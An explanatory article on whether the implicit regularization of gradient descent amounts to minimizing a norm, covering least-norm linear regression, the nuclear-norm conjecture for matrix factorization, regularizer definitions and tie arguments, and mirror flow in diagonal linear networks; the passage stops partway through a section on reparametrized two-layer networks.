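# Can the implicit regularization of gradient descent be described as minimizing a norm?

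## What is implicit regularization, and why was a norm expected to describe it?

Implicit regularization, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach certain solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Regularizing a model ordinarily means adding a penalty to the training objective, for instance on the size of the weights, so that of two models with the same fit, the one with the smaller penalty scores better. Regularization is implicit when the objective has no such penalty and training still reliably reaches a particular kind of solution. Modern neural networks usually have more adjustable parameters than training examples, so the data alone do not determine what a network learns. Since the mid-2010s, theorists have debated whether gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, reaches the solution with the smallest value of some norm,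 which is a mathematical measure of size.

### Fitting with too many parameters

A training procedure adjusts the parameters w of a model so as to reduce a loss L(w), a number that measures the misfit on the training examples and equals zero when the model fits all of them exactly. A setting of the parameters with zero loss is a zero-loss solution. When parameters outnumber examples there are usually infinitely many, and two parameters and one example are enough to see why. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), and the only training example pairs the input (1, 2) with the output 5. Any parameters with

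w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

then fit perfectly. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) all do, as does every other point on the line through them. For the new input (1, 0), however, these four models predict 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Real networks have the same freedom on a much larger scale. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures, but roughly 10% on new ones, the same as guessing. With the true labels, and without a weight penalty or artificially varied training pictures, the same network reached 100% on its training pictures and 85.75% on new ones. Adding both raised accuracy on new pictures only to 89.05%.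 The network could evidently have memorized its data in a useless way, and explicit regularization was not the main thing that prevented it.

The idea that a norm might be responsible is slightly older. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits and gradually increased the layer's width. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to reach zero training error. On the classical view, adding more units after that should have caused overfitting, but the test error kept falling. They inferred that something other than the number of parameters was limiting the complexity of the result. They suggested that it might be the norm of the weights, a measure of their overall size, because a wider network may be able to fit the same data with a smaller norm.

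### Linear regression, where the answer is a norm

For one kind of model this guess is a theorem with a short proof. Gradient descent repeats the update

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where the gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss in each parameter and η is the step size. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which w follows the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w).

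In linear regression the model predicts the inner product w·x, and with examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) the squared loss is ½Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Its gradient is Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, a weighted sum of the input vectors. Every update therefore adds a combination of the inputs, and if training starts at w = 0, the parameters never leave the span of the data, that is, the set of all such combinations. Suppose training converges to a zero-loss solution w\*. Any other zero-loss solution w gives the same outputs on the training inputs, so the difference v = w − w\* satisfies v·xᵢ = 0 for every i. Since w\* is itself a combination of the xᵢ, v is perpendicular to w\* as well, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

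‖w‖² = ‖w\*‖² + ‖v‖².

Every other solution is longer. Gradient descent from zero has found the zero-loss solution of least Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector.

In the example the only input is (1, 2), so the parameters always have the form c(1, 2). The equation becomes 5c = 5, so c = 1 and the solution is (1, 2). Its length is √5 ≈ 2.24, compared with 2.5 for (0, 2.5), √10 ≈ 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). With a step size of 0.1, c takes the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, halving its distance to 1 at each step. As long as training converges, the step size affects only how fast it approaches (1, 2).

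Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that the argument still holds if each step uses only a random subset of the examples, because the updates still lie in the span of the data. It also holds with momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next, when training starts from zero. From another starting point, gradient descent reaches the zero-loss solution nearest to that point. For instance, from (1, 0) it arrives at (1.8, 1.6).

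The theorem establishes where training ends, but not whether the result predicts well. Zhang and colleagues computed least-norm solutions of this type for handwritten digits, with a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

### Norms, quasi-norms and rank

Whether other models minimize a norm depends on what counts as a norm. A norm assigns to each vector or matrix v a number ‖v‖ that is zero only for v = 0, scales in proportion to v (‖cv‖ = |c|‖v‖), and obeys the triangle inequality ‖u + v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖. A quasi-norm keeps the other conditions but relaxes the triangle inequality to ‖u + v‖ ≤ c(‖u‖ + ‖v‖) for some constant c ≥ 1. For example, (√|a| + √|b|)² is a quasi-norm for vectors (a, b), but not a norm, because it equals 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 4 for their sum, where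 the triangle inequality allows at most 2.

The most important measures for matrices depend only on the singular values. A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A low-rank matrix has few independent rows, and its other rows are combinations of those. The Schatten-p measure is (Σσᵢᵖ)^(1/p), which is a norm for p ≥ 1 and a quasi-norm for p below 1. For p = 1 it is the nuclear norm (or trace norm), the sum of the singular values. For p = 2 it is the Frobenius norm, the Euclidean length of the matrix read as one long list of entries. As p shrinks towards zero, σᵢᵖ tends to 1 for each nonzero σᵢ, so the sum Σσᵢᵖ tends to the rank.

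Rank takes only whole-number values and is hard to minimize numerically, so Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* proposes a continuous substitute. The effective rank is eᴴ, where H = −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ is the Shannon entropy of the proportions pᵢ, and each pᵢ is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The entropy is larger when the proportions are more even. The diagonal matrix diag(3, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, which give proportions 0.75 and 0.25, an entropy of about 0.562 and an effective rank of about 1.75. For diag(3, 0.01), the rank is still 2, but the effective rank is only about 1.02.

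| Measure | diag(3, 1) | diag(6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm (Schatten-1) | 4 | 8 |
| Frobenius norm (Schatten-2) | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| Schatten-½ quasi-norm | 7.46 | 14.93 |
| Rank | 2 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Doubling a matrix doubles all its norms and quasi-norms but does not change its rank or effective rank. So neither rank nor effective rank is a norm, and a procedure that minimizes one of them need not keep any norm small.

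### Matrix completion as a test case

Most of the debate has used matrix completion, the problem of predicting the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. The usual example is a table of film ratings, with a row for each user, a column for each film and most cells empty. The known entries serve as training examples and the missing ones as the test. Any numbers in the empty cells are consistent with the data, so the problem can't be solved without further assumptions. One usually assumes that the true matrix has low rank.

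A two-by-two matrix with first row (1, 2) and second row (3, ?) has one missing entry. Filling it with 6 makes the second row three times the first and gives the only completion of rank 1. Filling it with 1 gives the smallest nuclear norm, 5, compared with about 7.07 for the rank-1 completion. Filling it with 0 gives the smallest Frobenius norm. With so little data, the prediction depends on which measure is minimized. When many entries are known and the true matrix has low rank, minimizing the nuclear norm usually does better, and under certain technical conditions it recovers the true matrix exactly. This made nuclear norm minimization a standard method for matrix completion long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

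Gradient descent on the entries themselves cannot fill in the missing entry. The loss does not depend on that entry, so the gradient there is zero and the entry stays at its starting value of 0. This is the linear regression theorem with the Frobenius norm in place of Euclidean length. Matrix factorization keeps the same loss but writes the matrix as a product W = W₂W₁ and runs gradient descent on the entries of the two factors. This product is a neural network with two layers and no nonlinearity, and W is the matrix the network computes. If the factors are large enough, the factorization can still produce any matrix, but it changes the path that gradient descent takes. For a symmetric product X = UUᵀ, gradient flow on U moves X along −(GX + XG), up to a constant factor, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X. Gradient flow on X itself would move it along −G. The motion now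 depends on the current X, and from a small start the directions in which X is already large tend to grow faster.

A known identity, which Neyshabur and colleagues had drawn attention to, gave a reason to expect the nuclear norm in this setting. The nuclear norm of W is the smallest possible value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), in Frobenius norms, over all factorizations W = VUᵀ. For diag(3, 1), the best choice is U = V = diag(√3, 1), which gives ½(4 + 4) = 4. If gradient descent on the factors ended at the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights, as it does in linear regression, the product would have the smallest nuclear norm of any zero-loss matrix. But the regression proof does not apply here, because the updates to the factors do not stay in a fixed span.

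### The nuclear norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) turned the expectation into a precise conjecture. Informally, they conjectured that small steps and a near-zero start lead to the solution of least nuclear norm. They considered symmetric matrices X with no negative eigenvalues, written as X = UUᵀ with U square, and data consisting of linear measurements of X. A measurement may be a single entry, as in matrix completion, or a weighted sum of entries. Gradient flow starts from any fixed full-rank matrix multiplied by a small number α, and runs to its end point. They conjectured that if these end points approach a limit as α goes to zero, and the limit fits the data exactly, then it has the least nuclear norm of all matrices of this kind that fit the data.

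In one set of the experiments behind it, the team tried to recover a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries of a symmetric matrix of that size. Gradient descent on the full-size factor recovered the matrix well when it started near zero and took small steps. With only 25 measurements, recovery was impossible, but the solutions still had low nuclear norm, which suggested that the bias did not depend on recovery being possible. The team also tested 3-by-3 matrices with four known entries. They tried all 15 valid patterns and ten values for each known entry, 150,000 combinations in all, and discarded those with no valid completion. From starting sizes of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, nearly all the runs ended close to the minimum nuclear norm, with deviations that numerical error could explain. The agreement was worse from a starting size of 1.

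A test on real data fit the conjecture less closely. On about 100,000 film ratings from 943 users, gradient descent on the factors reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, about 6% above the true minimum of 8,391, while gradient descent directly on the matrix entries reached 20,912. The factorized solution predicted held-out ratings slightly better than the minimum-norm solution did, with a test error of 0.263 against 0.288. Gunasekar and colleagues also noted gaps in some of the simulations. They attributed these to a starting point not close enough to zero or to numerical approximation, but allowed that the conjecture might need weakening.

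They also proved a special case, in which the measurement matrices commute (the order of multiplication makes no difference) and X starts at α times the identity. Commuting symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors, so the problem splits into separate one-dimensional ones. Along each shared eigenvector, the eigenvalue of X starts at α and changes by an exponential factor. When α is tiny, an eigenvalue must grow enormously to reach a visible size, and in the limit only the directions with the largest growth do. This is the optimality condition for least nuclear norm. In matrix completion the measurement matrices generally do not commute, so the formula for the path of X no longer holds.

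Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, gave another case. Their measurements need not commute but must satisfy the restricted isometry property, meaning they approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Random measurements have this property if there are enough of them. Gradient descent with finite steps and a small initialization then comes close to the true low-rank matrix, which is also the matrix of least nuclear norm that fits the measurements.

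This second proof has a weakness as evidence for the conjecture. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, observed that when there is enough data for recovery, the solution with the least nuclear norm is also the solution with the least rank, so success there cannot show whether gradient descent minimizes nuclear norm or rank. Only problems with too little data for recovery can distinguish the two, and the original experiments had shown gaps in such problems. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gave a counterexample showing that the conjecture is false in general.

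### A norm for every architecture

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, describe a broader hope that the regression theorem would extend to neural networks if the Euclidean norm were replaced with another norm or quasi-norm, possibly one that depends on the architecture and the optimizer. The nuclear norm was one candidate for this replacement.

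A corollary in the 2017 paper shows why this seemed reasonable. In the earlier example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, we can write each parameter as a square, wᵢ = uᵢ², and run gradient flow on u₁ and u₂. The logarithm of u₂ then changes at twice the rate of the logarithm of u₁. If w₁ and w₂ both start at α, then w₁ = √(αw₂) throughout, and as α goes to zero the solution tends to (0, 2.5) instead of (1, 2). This solution has the smallest sum of absolute values, 2.5 against 3. The data and the loss are unchanged, so rewriting the parameters was enough to replace one norm with another. It was natural to suppose that gradient descent on deeper and nonlinear networks would minimize other norms that were harder to find.

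Norms were also attractive for practical reasons. Statisticians already knew how to derive guarantees about prediction on new data from a bound on the nuclear norm and similar quantities, so they could have applied that theory once the norm was identified. If a norm had fully described implicit regularization, one could also have worked out what a network would learn by solving a minimization problem, without following its training. According to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026), most theory still describes implicit regularization as a bias towards simpler functions, often through minimization of a norm or of rank, although rigorous analysis is generally limited to simple settings.

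## What would count as writing the bias down as an objective?

Whether other models have a description like the one for linear regression depends on what counts as a description. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, give the definition behind most attempts to find one. Fix a model, a training procedure and a starting point. An explicit regularizer is then a function R that assigns a number to every setting θ of the parameters, such that for every dataset on which training converges to a zero-loss solution θ\*,

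R(θ\*) ≤ R(θ) for all θ with zero loss on that dataset.

For linear regression initialized at zero, R(θ) = ‖θ‖ meets this condition. Datasets on which training diverges or gets stuck at a positive loss do not count for or against R. If several zero-loss solutions share the lowest value of R, training only has to end at one of them.

The same R has to work for every dataset. It is easy to construct many functions that are lowest at one known endpoint, so a single endpoint cannot identify the right one. For example, Rudoler and colleagues trained a linear regression with ten coefficients and stopped it early. In theory, this is equivalent to adding a penalty θᵀΛθ to the loss, where Λ is a symmetric matrix with 55 free entries. One training run gives only ten equations for those entries. The diagonal Λ they fitted to one run differed from the theoretical matrix, but training with it as an explicit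 penalty gave exactly the same weights as stopping early. They recovered the full matrix only after combining runs on ten datasets.

### What R may depend on

The hope described earlier was that R would be a norm or quasi-norm. The definition also allows rank, effective rank or any other function, so it is much easier to satisfy.

R may depend on the model, as the earlier example with squared parameters showed. Razin and Cohen point out that it must, because variants of gradient descent do not reach a solution of least norm on some specially constructed objectives.

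R may also depend on the starting point. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied linear models whose coefficients have the form wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², with every uᵢ and vᵢ starting at α. Every coefficient therefore starts at zero, whatever α is. Yet as α goes to zero, gradient flow reaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, and as α grows it approaches the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. The formula for R must therefore contain α. Letting R depend on α or on the optimizer does not weaken the description, because whoever trains the model chooses both before seeing any data.

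We must also choose whether R measures the parameters or the learned function (the map from inputs to outputs). Many parameter settings can compute the same function. For example, multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6 and then by 1. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) therefore treats the bias on the parameters and its effect on the learned function as separate problems.

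Assuming that training minimizes the size of the weights can lead to the wrong R. Suppose a linear model has three coefficients of the form wᵢ = uᵢ³ − vᵢ³, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights, and the data require w₂ = w₃ and w₁ + 2.1w₂ = 2.1. Both (0, 1, 1) and (2.1, 0, 0) fit. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is 2 for (0, 1, 1) and about 1.64 for (2.1, 0, 0), so penalizing that sum would favor (2.1, 0, 0). But according to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), gradient flow on such a model, started near zero, minimizes a different R, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. That sum is 2 for (0, 1, 1) and 2.1 for (2.1, 0, 0), so training ends near (0, 1, 1).

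Finally, one can require only that R(θ\*) be close to the minimum. For wide networks, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) cites a bound of this kind by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, under which the distance from the starting point to the endpoint is at most a certain multiple of the distance to the nearest solution. That multiple is at least 4. Such a bound can allow solutions with very different predictions. In the earlier example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the model's prediction for the input (1, 0) is w₁, which ranges from about −6.7 to 8.7 among solutions up to four times as long as the shortest one.

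### Two empty regularizers

It is less clear how far R may depend on the data. Some dependence is harmless. For example, the early-stopping penalty above depends on the training inputs, but it can be computed from a formula without any training. R might also depend on the distribution the data come from, though not on the particular sample.

If the regularizer can depend on the data in any way, every deterministic training procedure has an explicit regularizer. Vardi and Shamir note that one can set R(θ, D) to 0 if θ is the solution that training returns on the dataset D, and to 1 otherwise. Training then minimizes R by construction. The same construction works for a procedure that always returns the worst zero-loss solution. Evaluating R requires training the model first, so R cannot be used to predict the result. Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for an R that depends on the data "in some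 simple way", but do not define "simple".

The other empty regularizer does not depend on the data. Let R(θ) = 7 for every θ. Every zero-loss solution then minimizes R, including the one that training reaches, so R meets the definition without ruling out any solution.

Even if R is required not to be constant, it can be uninformative. One can set R to 0 at every point where training ends on some dataset and to 1 everywhere else. This R always satisfies the definition, but knowing it may still tell us almost nothing about which solution training will reach on a given dataset. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) excludes some functions of this kind by requiring that R not be constant away from zero and that, wherever R is high, it also be nearly as high at all nearby points. The second condition excludes a function that penalizes only isolated points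 that the algorithm never reaches.

An R can meet such conditions and still be weak. Vardi and Shamir considered a network that computes v·max(0, w·x), where the number v and the vector w are the parameters. From a start near zero, gradient flow keeps v close to the length of w, a property known as balancedness. An R can express a preference for balanced parameters. But doubling v and halving w leaves the network's output unchanged, so every function the network can compute with a positive v can also be computed with balanced parameters. This preference therefore does not favor any of these functions over another.

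### The tie test

To check whether R can be informative, suppose that two datasets, A and B, have exactly the same zero-loss solutions, but training ends at a on A and at b on B. By definition, R(a) ≤ R(b) because b also fits A, and R(b) ≤ R(a) because a also fits B, so R(a) = R(b).

Linear regression never produces such a tie between different points. A dataset containing only the input (1, 2) with output 5 has the same line of solutions as one containing only the input (2, 4) with output 10, and gradient descent from zero ends at the weights (1, 2) on both. If training ended at different points on the two datasets, the Euclidean norm could not be the regularizer, because only one point on the line has the smallest norm.

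An invented case with three models, a, b and c, shows how ties can accumulate.

| Dataset | Models that fit | Training ends at | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | a | R(a) ≤ R(b) and R(a) ≤ R(c) |
| 2 | a, b, c | b | R(b) ≤ R(a), so R(a) = R(b) |
| 3 | b, c | c | R(c) ≤ R(b), so all three are equal |

Datasets 1 and 2 alone still allow a useful R. For example, R could be 0 for a and b and 1 for c, which would mean that training never ends at c when a or b fits. Dataset 3 rules this out, so only a constant R remains.

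Economists reason the same way when they infer people's preferences from their choices. Suppose a diner chooses from a menu of soup, salad and pie, ordering soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday. If one fixed ranking of the dishes explains both orders, the diner must be indifferent between soup and salad. If Wednesday's menu has only salad and pie, and the diner orders pie, the ranking must place all three dishes level, so it no longer predicts anything. The diner may still have a regular habit, such as ordering soup on cold days, but the habit depends on something other than the menu. In training, the menu is the set of zero-loss solutions. Two datasets can have the same set but produce different gradients during training, which can lead to different solutions.

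The test also works when the two sets of solutions differ, as long as each endpoint fits the other dataset. Dauber and colleagues used this version, constructing two convex losses that are both minimized at (0, 1) and at a second point on the same horizontal line. From zero, gradient descent ends at (0, 1) on one loss and at the second point on the other, so R must be equal at the two points.

This single tie excludes every strongly convex R, meaning every function that curves upward at least as fast as some multiple of the squared Euclidean norm. Such a function would be lower halfway between the two points, and the halfway point also minimizes both losses. Excluding every nonconstant function requires many more ties, which Vardi and Shamir obtained for a single ReLU neuron, a model that outputs max(0, w·x).

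### No norm, no function and no simplicity bias

Negative results are sometimes described as stronger than they are. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, summarize earlier work by Vardi and Shamir as showing that the implicit bias "does not exist in the worst-case". Vardi and Shamir proved only that no nonconstant function of the parameters describes it exactly. Lai and colleagues also report that, on typical high-dimensional data, training ends close to the minimum-norm solution. Dauber and colleagues, whose theorems are also negative, write that "some form of an implicit bias always exists".

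There are three different claims here: that no norm describes the bias, that no function of the parameters describes it, and that training does not favor simple solutions.

To prove that no norm describes the bias, one needs, for each norm, a dataset on which training reaches a solution that does not minimize that norm among zero-loss solutions. The dataset may differ from norm to norm. Arora and colleagues conjectured that such datasets exist for matrix factorization, for quasi-norms as well as norms. Razin and Cohen proved the stronger result that a single dataset rules out all norms and quasi-norms.

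But showing that a procedure doesn't minimize any norm doesn't rule out other functions. Suppose the solutions are positive numbers and a procedure always ends at the largest one that fits. No norm describes this, because larger positive numbers have larger norms, so minimizing a norm would select the smallest. Yet minimizing R(w) = −w describes it exactly. Arora and colleagues warned that the word "regularization" itself inclines researchers towards familiar penalties, such as norms. Razin and Cohen suggest that minimizing rank may be a more useful way to understand their example.

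A proof that no function R of the parameters describes the bias must show that enough parameter settings tie under R to force every such R to be constant. For this model, that also rules out every norm, since a norm is never constant away from zero. It also rules out every function of what the network computes, because such a function is also a function of the parameters.

Even so, training may strongly favor simple solutions. Imagine 100 models numbered from simplest to most complex, and datasets that each rule out all the models below some number k. Suppose that, for each k below 100, training ends at model k on some of these datasets and at model k + 1 on others. Then R(1) = R(2), R(2) = R(3) and so on, so R is constant, even though training always ends at one of the two simplest models that fit. Similarly, for a single ReLU neuron, Vardi and Shamir proved that R must be constant away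 from zero, but also that gradient flow from zero never ends at a solution more than twice as long as the shortest.

Showing that training does not favor simple solutions would require choosing a measure of simplicity and a baseline, such as zero-loss solutions drawn at random, and finding that trained models are no simpler than the baseline. Neither a proof that training misses the minimum of every norm nor a collection of ties makes this comparison. A negative result would apply only to the chosen measure and would not mean that no R exists. For example, the procedure that always ends at the largest number has an exact regularizer but does not favor small numbers.

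The limited evidence from matrix factorization suggests that gradient descent favors simple solutions. Arora and colleagues found that when too few entries were known for recovery, gradient descent did not minimize the nuclear norm, but reached a solution with lower effective rank than the one with the smallest nuclear norm. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, concluded that researchers had no explicit R for matrix factorization, but could view gradient descent as a rough method for minimizing rank in that setting.

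## When does a norm or another explicit function provably describe the result?

For several models simpler than matrix factorization, an explicit regularizer provably describes the result of gradient descent. Most of the proofs extend the argument for linear regression to other ways of measuring distance.

### Mirror flow

Gradient flow moves w with velocity −∇L(w). Mirror flow applies the same push to a transformed version of w. One chooses a potential Φ, a strictly convex function of w, and requires

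d/dt ∇Φ(w) = −∇L(w).

If Φ(w) = ½‖w‖², then ∇Φ(w) = w, so mirror flow is gradient flow. For other potentials, the chain rule gives dw/dt = −[∇²Φ(w)]⁻¹∇L(w), so w moves faster in directions where Φ curves less.

The potential also sets a kind of distance, the Bregman divergence:

D(w, w₀) = Φ(w) − Φ(w₀) − ∇Φ(w₀)·(w − w₀).

D(w, w₀) is the height of Φ at w above the plane tangent to its graph at w₀. It is zero when w = w₀ and positive otherwise, but D(w, w₀) and D(w₀, w) generally differ. For Φ(w) = ½‖w‖², it is half the squared Euclidean distance. If Φ has its minimum at w₀, then D(w, w₀) is Φ(w) minus a constant, so the solution closest to w₀ is the one with the lowest Φ.

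Suppose that a linear model has more coefficients than examples, that its loss depends only on its predictions, and that mirror flow from w₀ converges to a zero-loss solution w\*. Then w\* has the smallest D(w, w₀) of all zero-loss solutions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, credit this theorem to earlier work by Gunasekar and colleagues. The proof follows the one for linear regression. The total change in ∇Φ, which is ∇Φ(w\*) − ∇Φ(w₀), is a combination of the inputs, so it is perpendicular to w − w\* for any other zero-loss solution w. Writing out the divergences gives

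D(w, w₀) = D(w, w\*) + D(w\*, w₀) + [∇Φ(w\*) − ∇Φ(w₀)]·(w − w\*).

The last term is zero, which leaves the generalized Pythagorean theorem. Since D(w, w\*) is positive, w is farther from the start than w\* is.

The theorem is useful because ordinary gradient flow on a rewritten linear model is often a mirror flow on its coefficients. In the earlier example with wᵢ = uᵢ², the potential is Σwᵢ(ln wᵢ − 1), up to a constant factor. Its gradient is the vector of logarithms ln wᵢ, which is why the two logarithms changed at a fixed ratio.

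### The diagonal linear network

The best-understood case is the earlier model with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and every weight starting at α. Theorists call it a diagonal linear network, because each input has its own hidden units and the weight matrices are therefore diagonal. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss in wᵢ. Gradient flow then gives

duᵢ/dt = −2uᵢgᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2vᵢgᵢ,

so the product uᵢvᵢ stays at α² throughout training. If Sᵢ is the integral of −gᵢ over the training time so far, then uᵢ = α·exp(2Sᵢ) and vᵢ = α·exp(−2Sᵢ). It follows that wᵢ = 2α² sinh(4Sᵢ), or

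¼ arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) = Sᵢ.

The left side changes at the rate −gᵢ, which is the definition of mirror flow. Integrating it over wᵢ gives, up to a constant factor, the potential found by Woodworth and colleagues:

Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Q has its minimum at the starting point w = 0, so a run that converges to zero loss ends at the zero-loss solution with the lowest Q. Near zero, q(z) is close to z²/4. For large |z| it grows like |z| ln|z|, and since the logarithm changes slowly, q is then almost proportional to |z|. Q therefore behaves like the squared Euclidean norm when α is large, because every wᵢ/α² is then small, and like the sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm) when α is small.

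The table shows this for the earlier example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Its last column gives the penalty for (1, 0) divided by the penalty for (0.71, 0.71). Both vectors have length 1, so the ratio would be 1 for a Euclidean penalty. It would be 0.71 for the ℓ1 norm.

| Starting scale α | Solution reached | ℓ1 norm | Euclidean norm | Q(1, 0) / Q(0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
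| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.58 | 2.43 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.51 | 2.49 | 0.74 |

The choice of α can determine whether the model learns anything useful. If only r of the d true coefficients are nonzero, learning by minimizing the ℓ1 norm takes on the order of r ln d examples, whereas minimizing the Euclidean norm takes on the order of d.

Woodworth and colleagues found that the Euclidean limit is easier to reach than the ℓ1 limit. A moderately large α closely approximates the Euclidean solution, but their guarantee for the ℓ1 solution requires an exponentially small α. They suggested that this might be why it had been hard to show the small-start limit clearly in matrix factorization experiments.

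Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, determined the exact rate when the ℓ1 solution is unique. In the notation used here, the distance to that solution shrinks in proportion to α^(2(1−ρ)), where ρ depends on the data and 0 ≤ ρ < 1. In the example ρ = ½, so the error is proportional to α, and the first coefficient falls from about 0.155 to 0.016 between the last two rows. In their experiments with noisy labels, ρ was very close to 1, so reducing α helped little. With D ≥ 3 layers (wᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ), the error shrinks in proportion to the starting value of uᵢᴰ, whatever ρ is.

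The relative sizes of the starting weights matter too, but only when α is not tiny. If u₁ and v₁ start at 2α while u₂ and v₂ start at α, the large-α penalty becomes w₁²/4 + w₂², and the solution moves from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25). The small-α limit is still (0, 2.5).

Woodworth and colleagues calculated how far the weights must travel from their starting values and showed that this distance is a different function from Q. The distance has the same limits as Q for large and small α, but it approaches the ℓ1 norm much faster than Q does as α shrinks.

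The large-α limit extends to many nonlinear networks. A model is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c, as in ReLU networks without bias terms. For such models, under technical conditions, Chizat and colleagues showed that training from very large initial parameters approaches training of the model's linear approximation at those parameters. The regression theorem then applies to the approximation, and the result minimizes a norm determined by the gradients at the start. In this setting, called the kernel regime, the network keeps the features it started with, and no norm of this type can reproduce the preference for few nonzero coefficients.

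Even for the diagonal network, Q is fixed only under plain gradient flow. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025) showed in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* that weight decay, an explicit penalty on the squared weights, changes the potential during training. In the diagonal network, it shrinks the products uᵢvᵢ, which changes the potential as a smaller α would. The products stay small after the penalty is switched off, so the potential stays closer to the ℓ1 norm. Large steps and noise also alter the potential, as a later section explains.

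### When the order of the pushes matters

Li and colleagues asked which other rewritten models train as mirror flows. Suppose each coefficient wᵢ is a function Gᵢ(θ) of the trained parameters θ. The gradient of the loss is then Σgᵢ∇Gᵢ(θ), where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ. Training therefore moves θ along a combination of the fields ∇G₁, ∇G₂ and so on, in proportions that depend on the data and change over time. Two fields commute if following each for a fixed time leads to the same point in either order.

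If all the fields commute, the coefficients depend only on the total push along each field, which is the integral Sᵢ from before. Inverting this relation gives ∇Φ, as the arcsinh formula did for the diagonal network. Li and colleagues proved that when the fields commute and some regularity conditions hold, gradient flow on θ is always a mirror flow on w, with a potential that depends on G and the starting point but not on the data or the loss. The diagonal network's fields commute because each Gᵢ involves only its own uᵢ and vᵢ.

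Matrix factorization does not, even in the smallest case. Let X = UUᵀ, where U is a single column with entries a and b, so that the entries of X are a², ab and b². Following the gradient of a² for a suitable time doubles a and leaves b alone. Following the gradient of ab for a suitable time turns (a, b) into (1.25a + 0.75b, 0.75a + 1.25b). From (1, 1), the two orders give different results:

- Doubling a first leads to (2, 1) and then (3.25, 2.75), so ab is about 8.94.
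- Doubling a last leads to (2, 2) and then (4, 2), so ab is 8.

The total pushes are the same, but the resulting matrices differ. In matrix completion, the errors on the known entries determine when and how strongly each push acts, so the sequence of errors can affect the result. If the measurements involve only diagonal entries, the relevant fields commute, which is why Gunasekar and colleagues could prove their special case.

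For X = UUᵀ in general, Li and colleagues proved that some starting point and loss produce a path that is not a mirror flow for any potential. Their proof allows the loss to change during training, so it does not identify a fixed dataset on which the mirror-flow description fails. It also does not rule out an explicit regularizer, because mirror flow is only one way to obtain one.

### Mirror flow with a changing speed

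A linear network with two fully connected layers and a single output shows that the difference is real. It computes β·x with β = Wv, where the matrix W and the vector v contain the weights. Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, studied gradient flow from a balanced start, meaning WᵀW = vvᵀ. The balance persists throughout training and allows one to eliminate W and v from the equation for β:

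dβ/dt = −(‖β‖I + ββᵀ/‖β‖)∇L(β),

where I is the identity matrix. A push along β moves it twice as fast as an equal push at right angles to it. No potential has this matrix as its inverse Hessian, so β does not follow an ordinary mirror flow. An earlier theorem had also shown that β does not follow the gradient flow of any function.

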